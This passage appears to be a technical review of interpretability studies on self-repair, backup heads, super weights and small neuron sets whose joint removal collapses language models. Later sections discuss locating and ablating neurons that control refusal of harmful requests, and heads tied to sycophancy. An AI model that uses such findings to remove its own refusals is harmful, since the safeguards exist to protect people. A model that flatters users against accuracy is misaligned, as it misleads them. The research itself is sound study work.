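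The same experiments also showed that the backup heads differ from one another. Wang and colleagues had counted a head as a backup if its direct effect passed a 2% threshold after they removed the name movers. Only four of the eight backups behaved much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. One of the three, head 0 in layer 9, could not have changed its output, because none of the name movers comes before it.

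Other heads on the list did respond. Removing head 2 in layer 10 lowered the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Removing head 2 in layer 11 raised the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.24 after the name movers were removed, so this head switched from harmful to helpful. The eight heads therefore include real backups, heads that contributed alongside the name movers all along, and at least one that originally reduced the margin.

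### Self-repair in other models

The backup heads were an early example of self-repair, in which later components offset part of the harm from an ablation. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported self-repair between whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed one attention layer from Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, another layer compensated. They also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely token, much as the negative heads do in GPT-2 small.

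DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step. Dropout is a natural explanation for self-repair because it encourages networks to develop spare parts, but the self-repair in this model shows that dropout isn't necessary.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied single attention heads in several families of models, using general text instead of one task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), they found that self-repair was common but incomplete, and varied greatly from one prompt to another. They concluded that it probably had no single mechanism, and described two that contribute:

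- **Normalization.** Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains.
- **Anti-erasure.** Some late MLP neurons work against what an earlier head adds to the stream. When the head is gone, they do so less, which offsets some of the loss.

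Neither mechanism requires a spare copy of the removed head. Normalization strengthens whatever is left, including parts that favour a wrong answer, and anti-erasure only reduces existing opposition.

Normalization doesn't explain the backups in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking while fixing the normalization at its value in the intact model. The known backups kept 81% of their growth, and the score rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because other heads grew less.

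### Do backups switch on, or were they already responding?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant parts that become active when a primary part fails. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that in most compensation, the compensating parts already respond to the primary part in the intact model and work against it, so no dormant part has to become active. In their account, removing the primary part stops this opposition, and the change looks like repair.

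Removing the primary part once cannot show whether the later part switches on in response or was already responding, because its contribution should rise in both cases. Gradually weakening the primary part's signal could distinguish them. If the later part switches on, its contribution should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise, whereas if it was already responding, its contribution should change in proportion to the lost signal from the start.

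Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model classified factual statements as true or false. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact, using 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

In each model, they identified one or two neurons that account for a little over half of this margin, and called them the core. If a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, a dose λ sets the activation to

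$$\frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it takes the midpoint between that value and its partner's, which carries no information about which statement is true. At λ = −1 it takes its partner's value, which favours the wrong verdict.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed. They gave the component the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose, and recorded how much the margin fell. A positive contribution E means that the component supports the right verdict. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, they found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

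$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive γ is called a relay, because it passes the core's signal on.

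Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Most were single neurons, and the rest were directions in the outputs of attention heads or MLPs. There were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. This ratio is weak evidence about the models as a whole, because the researchers selected components whose output weights raise or lower words such as "true" and "fake".

The size of γ also tended to increase with the alignment between the core's output weights and the component's input weights (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). This supports the claim that the response is part of the trained network rather than a product of the ablation. But the alignment predicted a component's effect in the intact model about equally well, and it does not distinguish counterweights from relays.

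### How far the straight line holds

The figure of 68 out of 81 counts components that respond to the core, whether or not a straight line fits their responses well. Ahmad and colleagues tested linearity separately, by fitting lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicting the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

These predictions show that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly linear. Drawing a straight line between the measured points on either side of each new dose predicted the response with about a quarter of the squared error. A curve through the three points did better still. The curvature was small, however, and barely changed the estimates of γ.

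Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off, and only 10 of the 68 components still follow their straight lines. The straight-line account therefore applies only to activations between the two values that the core takes on a pair of statements.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The negative head that McDougall and colleagues had studied was by far the strongest, with a γ of −0.886, while the next strongest had −0.127. Two known backups had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of one of these backups also did not grow in the experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

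The tenth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. It receives much of the core's signal through the first negative head, and its response became nearly straight when the researchers controlled that head too. A curve can therefore come from a part left out of the core rather than from a switch.

### What a gradual removal shows

Gong and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on both accounts. Instead of removing the name movers all at once, they reduced their outputs in steps of a quarter. At each step, they measured the size of the backups' outputs and the harm from removing one backup as well, averaged over the eight:

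| Share of name-mover output removed | Size of backup output | Harm from also removing one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise in nearly equal steps from the start, as Ahmad and colleagues' account predicts. A shared threshold would have produced a flat stretch. But the table shows averages, so it does not rule out switches that turn on at different points for different heads or prompts.

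But the first row shows that removing one backup from the intact model lowers the margin by 0.047 on average. The backups therefore help a little in the intact model, which does not fit the idea that they work against the answer there. As a group, these eight heads are best described as always helping somewhat, and helping more as the name movers weaken. The straight-line formula allows this, because a component can have a negative γ and still make a positive contribution overall. Some of Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights are like this too. One in the Mistral model has an own contribution of +0.302 and a γ of −0.083, so it supports the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model.

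Ahmad and colleagues show that compensation can occur without dormant parts, which are components that barely respond to the core in the intact model and become active once the core is removed. Their formula does not cover such components, but they say that their results do not rule them out.

### Why the explanation matters for joint removal

The same self-repair can occur because a second part stops opposing the answer or because it starts supplying it, but removing both parts has different effects in the two cases. Suppose a primary part adds 1 to the margin, and a counterweight subtracts 0.4 whenever the primary part is present. The intact margin is 0.6. Removing the primary part lowers the margin to 0. This harm of 0.6, instead of the expected 1, looks like self-repair. Removing only the counterweight raises the margin to 1, a harm of −0.4. Removing both parts lowers the margin to 0,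 a harm of 0.6.

The interaction is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.4 = +0.4, so the pair is super-additive, even though removing both parts does no more harm than removing the primary part alone. A positive interaction can therefore come from a pure counterweight, which could never complete a synthetically lethal set. Lethality depends on whether removing the second part does harm once the first is gone.

The backups in GPT-2 small pass this test as a group. Removing them does 0.30 of harm in the intact model, but 1.02 once the name movers are gone, which raises the total harm from 0.28 to 1.30. If the backups had only stopped opposing the answer, removing them would not cause that loss, so they must be supplying part of the answer.

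Many of the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found would probably fail this test. They describe one counterweight from each of the four models in detail, and all four still pushed against the right verdict at a dose of 0, when the core carried no information. Removing them after the core would be more likely to help the model than to harm it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the strongest negative head in GPT-2 small raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. That is a change of 1.52, compared with 0.26 for head 2 in layer 10, the clearest backup in their results. Most of the negative head's change occurs because it no longer lowers the margin. Ranking pairs by their interaction would put the negative head far ahead, even though removing either head after the name movers does about the same harm.

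### When zero lies outside the natural range

The dose scale also shows what common ablations do to a component. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2.5 and each unit of dose changes the activation by 0.5, so setting the neuron to zero moves it five units from the midpoint. On the true statement, this is a dose of −5, which reverses the neuron's signal and makes it five times as strong. On the false statement, it is a dose of +5, which makes the normal signal five times as strong. In both cases, zeroing the neuron gives later layers an unusually strong signal that the statement is false, rather than removing the neuron's information.

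Setting an activation to zero removes its signal without distorting it only when the midpoint is zero, and Ahmad and colleagues found that the resting activation of specialized neurons is rarely zero. Replacing an activation with its average gives a dose near 0 for a typical pair, but the dose can be very large when the pair's activations are almost equal, and it reached 5.1 in their data. For the two name mover heads they used in GPT-2 small, the average fell outside the natural range on 8% of pairs for one head and 40% for the other. Using the value from another randomly chosen statement gives a dose near +1, which changes little, if the two statements have the same truth value, and near −1 if they differ.

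Large doses like these can cause the spoofing that Li and Janson described, in which the replacement value gives later layers false information. They can also change how much repair researchers measure, because a counterweight's response depends on the dose. Two studies that remove the same head in different ways may therefore report different amounts of compensation.

The ranking of backups in GPT-2 small holds up when heads are not set to zero. When Gong and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages or with outputs from other prompts, the score rose from 0.941 with zeros to 0.974 and 0.961, respectively. The sizes of the harms are less certain. The 0.28 and 1.30 come from setting heads to zero, and when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from another sentence instead, three of the backups showed almost no interaction with the name movers.

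## Searches for small sets of neurons whose joint removal wrecks a model

Removing the name movers and their backups damaged GPT-2 small on one task and left it mostly intact on unrelated text. Other researchers have looked for the smallest set of parts whose removal destroys a model's general ability. When this happens, perplexity usually rises by orders of magnitude. Some models collapse after losing a single part, so collapse alone doesn't show synthetic lethality.

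### Single points of failure

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero can raise a language model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. They called such weights super weights and found them in the down-projection, the matrix that converts an MLP's hidden values into the numbers the MLP adds to the residual stream.

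Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-choice questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can no longer predict text may therefore still rank four given answers fairly well. When they zeroed the largest weights in five other models, they measured no effect, so a weight's size doesn't show whether it is a super weight.

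Super weights matter because of the activations they produce. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur at two fixed positions in the residual stream, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the input, so they work like constants that later layers rely on. *House of Cards* (2024) traces the massive activations to the hidden values of an MLP, and Subramanian and colleagues credit Yu and colleagues with tracing them to super weights.

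Later attention heads attend heavily to the tokens with massive activations. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), setting massive activations to zero severely damages a model, but replacing them with their average does no significant harm. The model depends on these large values, but they carry almost no information about the current input. A search that removes parts by zeroing them can't distinguish the loss of a nearly constant value from the loss of a computation.

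Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, tested the link to the first token in GENERator, a model that generates DNA sequences. Zeroing one output row of an MLP, which stops the MLP from writing to one coordinate of the residual stream, raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.754. Removing the row's contribution only at the first token raised the loss to 8.722, while removing it at every other token left the loss at 6.386. The first token received 37.9% of the attention, 33 times what an even split would give it. The researchers didn't manipulate the attention, so they don't claim that the row creates the attention sink.

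They also tested how common single points of failure are. In each of 22 models of text or DNA, they chose one row with an unusually large output and zeroed it. The change in loss ranged from a 0.79% fall to a 699% rise. In 20 of the models, zeroing the chosen row did more harm than the median of five random rows from the same layer, but the typical difference was only 0.88% of the loss. Most of the chosen rows were therefore not single points of failure, but the test covered only one row per model and could have missed others.

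### Ranking neurons by noise and masking them in order

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looks for small sets of neurons whose joint removal makes a model collapse. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single output of any of the model's matrices, so a neuron in the down-projection corresponds to one output row of the MLP.

Their search has two stages. First, they give the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and add random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens. They repeat this 100 times and rank the neurons by how much their activations change on average. Second, they set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity on the passage has risen at least tenfold.

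They ran the search on 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Removing five neurons or fewer was enough to wreck twelve of the models, and the largest set had 45. Most of the neurons were in down-projections in the first or last layers. Removing four neurons from Llama-3.2-1B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.74 to 1.58 million. A model that gave equal probability to each of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so the damaged model does worse than uniform guessing because it assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

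The damage also appears in what the models write. After losing seven neurons, Llama-3.3-70B answered simple questions with rows of slashes. It and two other models of about the same size scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues used. Some of these benchmarks require an exact answer format, so a score of zero shows that a model can't write a usable answer but doesn't show that it has lost each skill separately.

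The tenfold threshold covers very different degrees of damage. Removing three neurons raised the perplexity of Gemma-7B from about 10 to more than 10²¹. Removing 45 neurons raised that of Qwen2.5-32B from 7.4 to 101, which the word "collapse" overstates. When Qin and colleagues raised the threshold to a hundredfold increase, they found no set within the top 1,000 neurons whose removal was enough to reach it in Qwen2.5-32B.

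Ranking neurons by activation size or by gradient worked much less well. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, removing up to 1,000 neurons chosen by either ranking raised perplexity only modestly. The noise ranking also measures neurons one at a time in the intact model, so it could still miss a backup whose activation doesn't respond to the noise.

The sets appear to form before fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into an assistant. Removing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B also made the earlier models Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B collapse. But further training can change how many neurons must be removed to cause collapse. A DeepSeek model made by retraining Llama-3.3-70B collapsed after losing only three neurons.

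### All fifteen subsets of four neurons

In two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues removed every possible subset of the four neurons their search had found. The resulting perplexities were:

| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| 0 | 18.48 | 13.67 |
| 1 | 18.31 | 13.67 |
| 2 | 18.42 | 13.54 |
| 3 | 18.12 | 13.44 |
| 0, 1 | 19.57 | 14.16 |
| 0, 2 | 19.68 | 13.98 |
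| 0, 3 | 19.19 | 14.02 |
| 1, 2 | 19.39 | 13.96 |
| 1, 3 | 18.98 | 14.19 |
| 2, 3 | 19.08 | 13.86 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 24.85 | 18.62 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 23.83 | 17.78 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 23.46 | 15.39 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 22.69 | 30.22 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Both models survive the loss of any three of the four neurons but collapse when they lose all four. This is the closest match to a synthetically lethal set in these searches.

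Perplexity exaggerates interactions, so its logarithm, the loss, gives a fairer test. In the 1B model, the four single removals raise the loss by a total of 0.09, while the joint removal raises it by 11.39. In the 3B model, the figures are 0.03 and 10.26. The choice of scale can't explain a difference this large.

Testing the neurons in pairs would have given almost no sign of the joint harm. In both models, removing any pair raises the loss by more than the sum of the two separate removals, but only by 0.016 to 0.039. In the Möbius expansion of the joint harm, the four-way term accounts for 10.6 of the 11.4 total in the 1B model and 8.9 of the 10.3 total in the 3B model, so about nine-tenths of the harm appears only when all four neurons are removed.

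The result also barely depends on the definition of failure. In the 1B model, the four neurons form a synthetically lethal set for any threshold between a 1.4-fold and an 88,000-fold rise in perplexity. In the 3B model, the range is about 2.3-fold to 28,000-fold. If a doubling of perplexity counted as failure, removing just neurons 1, 2 and 3 would be lethal in the 3B model, so the full set would no longer be minimal.

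### Why the other sets may not be minimal

Qin and colleagues report this test for only two of the 21 models. For the others, the search cannot show that a set is minimal, because it only adds neurons in ranked order. If a harmless neuron ranks above a critical one, the harmless neuron stays in the set. The sets of 28 and 45 neurons could contain many harmless neurons.

The search can also make one critical neuron look like a critical group. Suppose removing the third-ranked neuron alone would wreck the model. Removing the first neuron or the first two does little, and the model collapses once the third is removed as well. Perplexity then rises suddenly, the same pattern that Qin and colleagues describe as a phase transition and attribute to neurons working as a group.

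Their example from the DeepSeek model has this ambiguity. They asked the model for the capital of France and measured the probability of "Paris" as they removed three critical neurons one after another. The probability was 0.738 after the first removal, 0.457 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. They would have to remove the third neuron alone to show whether the first two contribute to the collapse. The paper says that single removals generally do little harm, but it gives a full set of single-removal results only for the two small Llama models.

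The five critical neurons that Qin and colleagues list for the instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B may not be a synthetically lethal set. Subramanian and colleagues made Llama-3-8B collapse by zeroing its published super weights. If one of the five neurons corresponds to a row that contains a super weight, removing that neuron alone may be enough to make the model collapse.

### Models that also process images

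Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ran a similar search on two models that describe images. LLaVA-1.5-7b collapsed after losing four neurons in down-projections, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32. Removing the same four neurons caused collapse on all ten kinds of object they tested. On pictures of cars, perplexity rose from 2.26 to 15,300. Removing four random neurons had a negligible effect.

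LLaVA could still write after losing 17% to 30% of the neurons in its image encoder, and its perplexity rose at most fourfold, but its descriptions no longer matched the pictures. The neurons that cause collapse are therefore in the language part of the model, as they are in text-only models.

The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons were removed from its down-projections. Lu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than LLaVA, but they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by the gradient. InstructBLIP's language model also derives from Llama-7B, which has a published super weight. Their ranking may have missed a much smaller lethal set. They acknowledge that the sets their method finds are sufficient for collapse but not necessarily minimal.

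They also found damage that appeared before perplexity changed. When they removed neurons from LLaVA's gate projections, perplexity stayed stable until the fifth removal. But by the fourth, a score for how well the text matched the image had fallen from 31 to 21, and they treat anything below 22 as chance level. A set of neurons can therefore look synthetically lethal when measured by perplexity, even though removing only some of them already ruins the model's answers.

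### Weakening the neurons instead of removing them

Qin and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the critical neurons by a fixed factor instead of setting them to zero. A factor of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a negative factor reverses their sign. The perplexities were:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B (7 neurons) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (3 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
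| 1 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.81 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Halving the activations does little harm, but reducing them to 30% causes collapse. This suggests that later layers work normally as long as the combined signal stays above some level. Several neurons could then be individually dispensable because the others keep the signal high enough, even if none of them changes its output to compensate. The earlier "ten parts" example had the same structure, except that the threshold here would be inside the network instead of in the measure of failure.

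Reversing the sign of these neurons' signal does far less harm than removing the signal. If the neurons carried ordinary information, we would expect reversal to disrupt later layers at least as much as removal. The result makes more sense if later layers mainly depend on a large value at these positions, whatever its sign. That would fit massive activations, and Qin and colleagues leave open a connection with attention sinks.

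Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not just outliers in scale, because the collapse is almost identical when the model calculates with 16, 32 or 64 bits per number. This rules out rounding errors as the cause, but a neuron can have an abnormally large activation at any precision. Their experiments only zeroed or rescaled the neurons, and zero is outside the natural range of a neuron with a large, steady activation. A more informative test would replace the neurons' activations with their averages, as earlier researchers did with massive activations. If the model still worked, the four neurons in the small Llama models would be several sources of one constant, not backups for a computation.

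### Two dispensable rows in a DNA model

The clearest lethal pair comes from DNABERT-2, a model that learns to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. Tzanakakis and colleagues zeroed two output rows in layer 9. Zeroing row 264 alone raised the loss by 0.0218, zeroing row 294 alone raised it by 0.0064, and zeroing both raised it by 2.0400. The two separate increases add up to only 0.0282, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 2.0118.

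A rise of 2.04 in loss multiplies perplexity by 7.7, which is severe but just short of the tenfold rise that Qin and colleagues count as collapse. The pair would count as synthetically lethal under a slightly lower threshold.

The interaction nearly disappears, falling to 0.0528, when both rows are reduced to half strength instead of removed. If it grew in proportion to the product of the two reductions, halving both rows would leave a quarter of it, or about 0.50. The measured value is about a tenth of that, so most of the interaction arises between half strength and complete removal. The critical neurons in the two 70-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full removal can cause a failure that one would not predict from smaller changes.

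To check whether the pair also stood out in a wider test, they took ten rows with large outputs, removed various combinations of them, and fitted two formulas to the resulting losses. One formula added a separate effect for each row, and the other also had a term for each of the 45 pairs. On 20 held-out combinations, the formula with pair terms explained 79% of the variance, against 58% for the additive one. Its largest pair term was for rows 264 and 294, although the fitting data didn't include the case where only those two were removed.

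Pair terms improved the predictions in all 100 alternative splits of the data. But the formula left 21% of the variance unexplained, and the researchers did not fit terms for three or more rows. Some of that variance may come from interactions like the four-way one in the Llama models.

### A second removal that rescues the model

Tzanakakis and colleagues found the opposite effect in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open language model from Hugging Face. They zeroed 36 of the 2,048 output rows in layer 7, one at a time, and then tested three of them in pairs:

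| Rows removed | Rise in loss | Sum of the single rises |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | 698.9% | |
| 161 | 287.2% | |
| 749 | 2.2% | |
| 227 and 161 | 866.6% | 986.1% |
| 227 and 749 | 772.9% | 701.1% |
| 161 and 749 | 2.1% | 289.4% |

Removing row 161 wrecks the model, but removing row 749 as well restores it almost completely. This synthetic rescue is much stronger than the partial rescue in GPT-2 small.

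A programming error could also produce this result. If the code restored row 161 before testing the pair, the joint removal would look harmless. The researchers therefore wrote a second, independent version of the test, which kept separate copies of the rows and measured the intact model again after each restoration. Every value matched exactly. The order of removal made no difference, and the restored model's loss matched the original's to ten significant figures.

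Tzanakakis and colleagues don't know why the rescue occurs. Of all pairs among the layer's 200 largest rows, rows 161 and 749 have weights that point in the most similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.395. They argue that this rules out the simplest explanation, in which the two rows produce opposite outputs that cancel. But the rows feed different positions in the stream, and a later layer could still subtract one from the other. Removing row 161 would then leave the signal from row 749 unopposed, and removing row 749 as well would eliminate that signal. They did not follow the activations through the later layers, which would be needed to test this.

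Row 161 appears to be a single point of failure in the intact model, but the model can do without it once row 749 is also removed. Testing one part at a time can therefore overestimate a component's importance as well as underestimate it.

The three pairs in SmolLM2 also differ in sign. Rows 227 and 749 are super-additive, while the other two pairs are sub-additive, even though all three rows are in the same layer. How one pair interacts is therefore a poor guide to how another will. Tzanakakis and colleagues describe the DNABERT-2 and SmolLM2 results as "single-model existence proofs, not population claims". They chose the rows for their unusually large outputs, so the results also don't show how often ordinary components interact.

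## Systematic tests of how often removals interact

To measure how often removing components together does far more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each one alone, researchers would have to choose components at random and remove them both separately and together. This would give a base rate for ordinary components, which the searches for critical sets could not provide.

Five studies have tested joint removals more systematically, though mostly on components that already seemed important. Three came up earlier, with the interaction formula. In the fourth, *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) removed attention heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In the fifth, *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) altered neurons in medical language models. The table describes all the results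 in the same terms, which may differ from those in the papers.

| Study | Components | Joint tests | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Perturbation Probing* | Neurons ranked highest for refusal | 105 pairs in each of four models, then 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B | Small where measurable, sign not given |
| *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* | Features in a single-cell model, mostly from the same biological pathway | 20 pairs and 8 triples | Sub-additive |
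| Jain and colleagues | Heads ranked highest for sycophancy | 6 pairs, and groups of 6 and 10 | Both signs |
| Shreyas and colleagues | Neurons ranked highest for medical exam questions | Groups of up to 32 in six models | Unknown, except for a hint in one model |
| *Mechanistic Tomography* | Name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small, refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B | Three pairs of head groups in GPT-2 small, held-out interventions in Qwen | Needed in GPT-2 small, not detected in Qwen |

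### Neurons that control refusal

The first token of a reply from a model trained to follow instructions usually shows whether the model will refuse a harmful request. *Perturbation Probing* therefore uses a refusal score, the average logit of tokens such as "Sorry" minus the average logit of tokens such as "Sure". To find the neurons that affect this score, the researchers swapped letters in key words, such as "methamphetamine", and recorded how each neuron's activation changed. They multiplied each change by how strongly the neuron's output weights push towards refusal, and ranked the neurons by the result.

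A ranking like this assumes that the effects of neurons add up. To check, the researchers took the top 15 neurons in each of four models and removed each of the 105 possible pairs. They then divided the absolute size of each interaction by that of the joint effect. In Qwen3-4B, this ratio averaged 0.022, or about 2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.064 for neurons in the same layer and 0.259 for neurons in different layers. In the other two models, the effects of removing single neurons were too small to measure reliably, and the averages of 0.74 to 1.48 are mostly noise.

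The low figure for Qwen3-4B is weak evidence about lethal pairs, because it covers only pairs in which at least one neuron changed the refusal score by more than 0.5 when removed alone. This excludes pairs of neurons that are each harmless alone, as in a lethal pair. The ratio also can't distinguish two perfect backups from two parts in series. Backups score 1 because the whole joint effect is interaction, and parts in series score 1 because their single effects add up to twice the joint effect.

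The location of the neurons also makes additivity more likely. The refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B are in the last seven of its 36 layers, and seven of the 15 in Llama-3.1-8B are in its last layer. Only the final rescaling and the conversion to logits follow the last layer, so those seven have almost no way to interact. The researchers argue that neurons in the same layer must be additive because each computes its activation from the same input. Removing one does leave the activations of the others unchanged, but later layers can still respond nonlinearly to the combined change. The two rows in DNABERT-2 were also in the same layer.

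In a second test, the researchers removed 184 pairs of neurons drawn from the top 30 in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs from the top 20 in Qwen3-4B. Each pair had one neuron in an earlier layer and one in a later layer. For each of 16 prompts, they added up the interactions and compared the total with the error left by the single-neuron estimates. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, so they concluded that the interactions were noise rather than a consistent correction.

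With 16 prompts, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The conclusion also applies only to the sum of 184 terms, which could hide a few strong pairs, and the published results for this test don't include the sizes of the individual interactions. The largest sample of pairs in these five studies therefore can't show how many were super-additive.

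Removing the top 50, 200 and 1,000 neurons from Llama-3.2-3B had 1.11, 1.22 and 1.37 times the predicted effect, while the predictions for Qwen3-4B were within 9%. But the predictions used only each neuron's direct effect on the score, calculated from its activation and output weights, and left out how later layers respond when a single neuron is missing. These indirect effects could explain the excess even if the removals don't interact. Removing 1,000 neurons also degraded about half of the Llama model's answers, so it damaged more than refusal.

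In the same paper, the researchers describe one pair of neurons as super-additive. They tested Qwen3.5-2B on 16 prompts containing false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, and the intact model corrected 14. Removing one neuron changed the answer on one prompt, removing the other changed it on two, and removing both changed it on five. This is a count of wrong answers, so two additive shifts in the margin could produce it, as in the earlier threshold example. The result held in five repeats, but each repeat used half of the same 16 prompts.

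### Features in a single-cell model

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping*, Ihor Kendiukhov experimented on a transformer called Geneformer. The components are features, which a second network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the residual stream. In a previous study, Kendiukhov removed 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway. All 20 pairs were sub-additive, and their median ratio was the 0.74 given earlier.

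He then removed eight triples of features, and every pair and single feature within them, in 200 cells each, and measured how much each removal changed the features in a later layer. The joint effect averaged 0.59 times the sum of the individual effects for the seven triples from a single pathway, and 0.56 times for the one triple that mixed two pathways. Of 5,000 effects on later features, 4,703 were sub-additive, 290 were additive and seven were super-additive, four of them from the mixed triple.

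Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed. The ratio does fall, from about 0.75 for the pairs within these triples to 0.59 for the triples, but the overlap between pairs predicts an even larger fall. If every pair has the same ratio r and there is no three-way interaction, the Möbius expansion gives

$$\frac{d(ABC)}{d(A)+d(B)+d(C)} = 2r-1.$$

With r at 0.75, the formula gives a ratio of 0.50 for the triples. The measured ratio is higher in all eight, so the three-way interaction is positive, at roughly a tenth of the summed single effects, even though the joint effect is far below that sum. This pattern fits features whose effects overlap, since parts in series also have negative pair interactions and a positive three-way interaction.

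These results are the most consistent among the five studies, but the choice of features probably explains part of that. Features from the same pathway tend to respond to related genes, so they are likely to overlap. One mixed triple is too few to show whether unrelated features behave the same way. The experiment also measured changes inside the network, not whether the network failed at a task.

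### Heads involved in sycophancy

Jain and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model trained to follow instructions. They gave it 948 social situations and told it to play someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They then set attention heads to zero and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after.

They tested six pairs of heads with the first persona:

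| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 head 9, layer 22 head 3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | +0.014 |
| Layer 26 head 6, layer 22 head 9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | +0.006 |
| Layer 26 head 6, layer 22 head 3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | +0.004 |
| Layer 22 head 10, layer 22 head 11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | −0.015 |
| Layer 22 head 9, layer 18 head 5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | −0.012 |
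| Layer 22 head 3, layer 18 head 5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | −0.013 |

They call the first three pairs "synergistic" and the last three "redundant", and describe the heads in the last three as backups that can substitute for one another. But in those three pairs, the joint effect is less than a third of the sum of the single effects, so removing both heads changes the predictions less than removing the more important one alone. This is closer to synthetic rescue. If the heads were backups, removing both should have more effect than the sum. Overlap doesn't explain the result either, because if two heads did exactly the same thing, removing both would have the same effect as removing one, which is half the sum.

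The measure itself may also be responsible for both signs. KL divergence has the same bias as Tomaszewski's squared measure of harm, because for small changes it is about half the variance of the changes in the logits. If removing one head changes the logits by a, removing the other changes them by b, and the two changes add exactly, the ratio of the joint effect to the sum is

$$1 + \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(a,b)}{\text{Var}(a)+\text{Var}(b)},$$

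which can be anything from 0 to 2, depending on how far the two changes point the same way. All six measured ratios, from 0.16 to 1.74, are within this range. The heads may therefore not interact at all, and a test would have to compare the changes in the logits directly.

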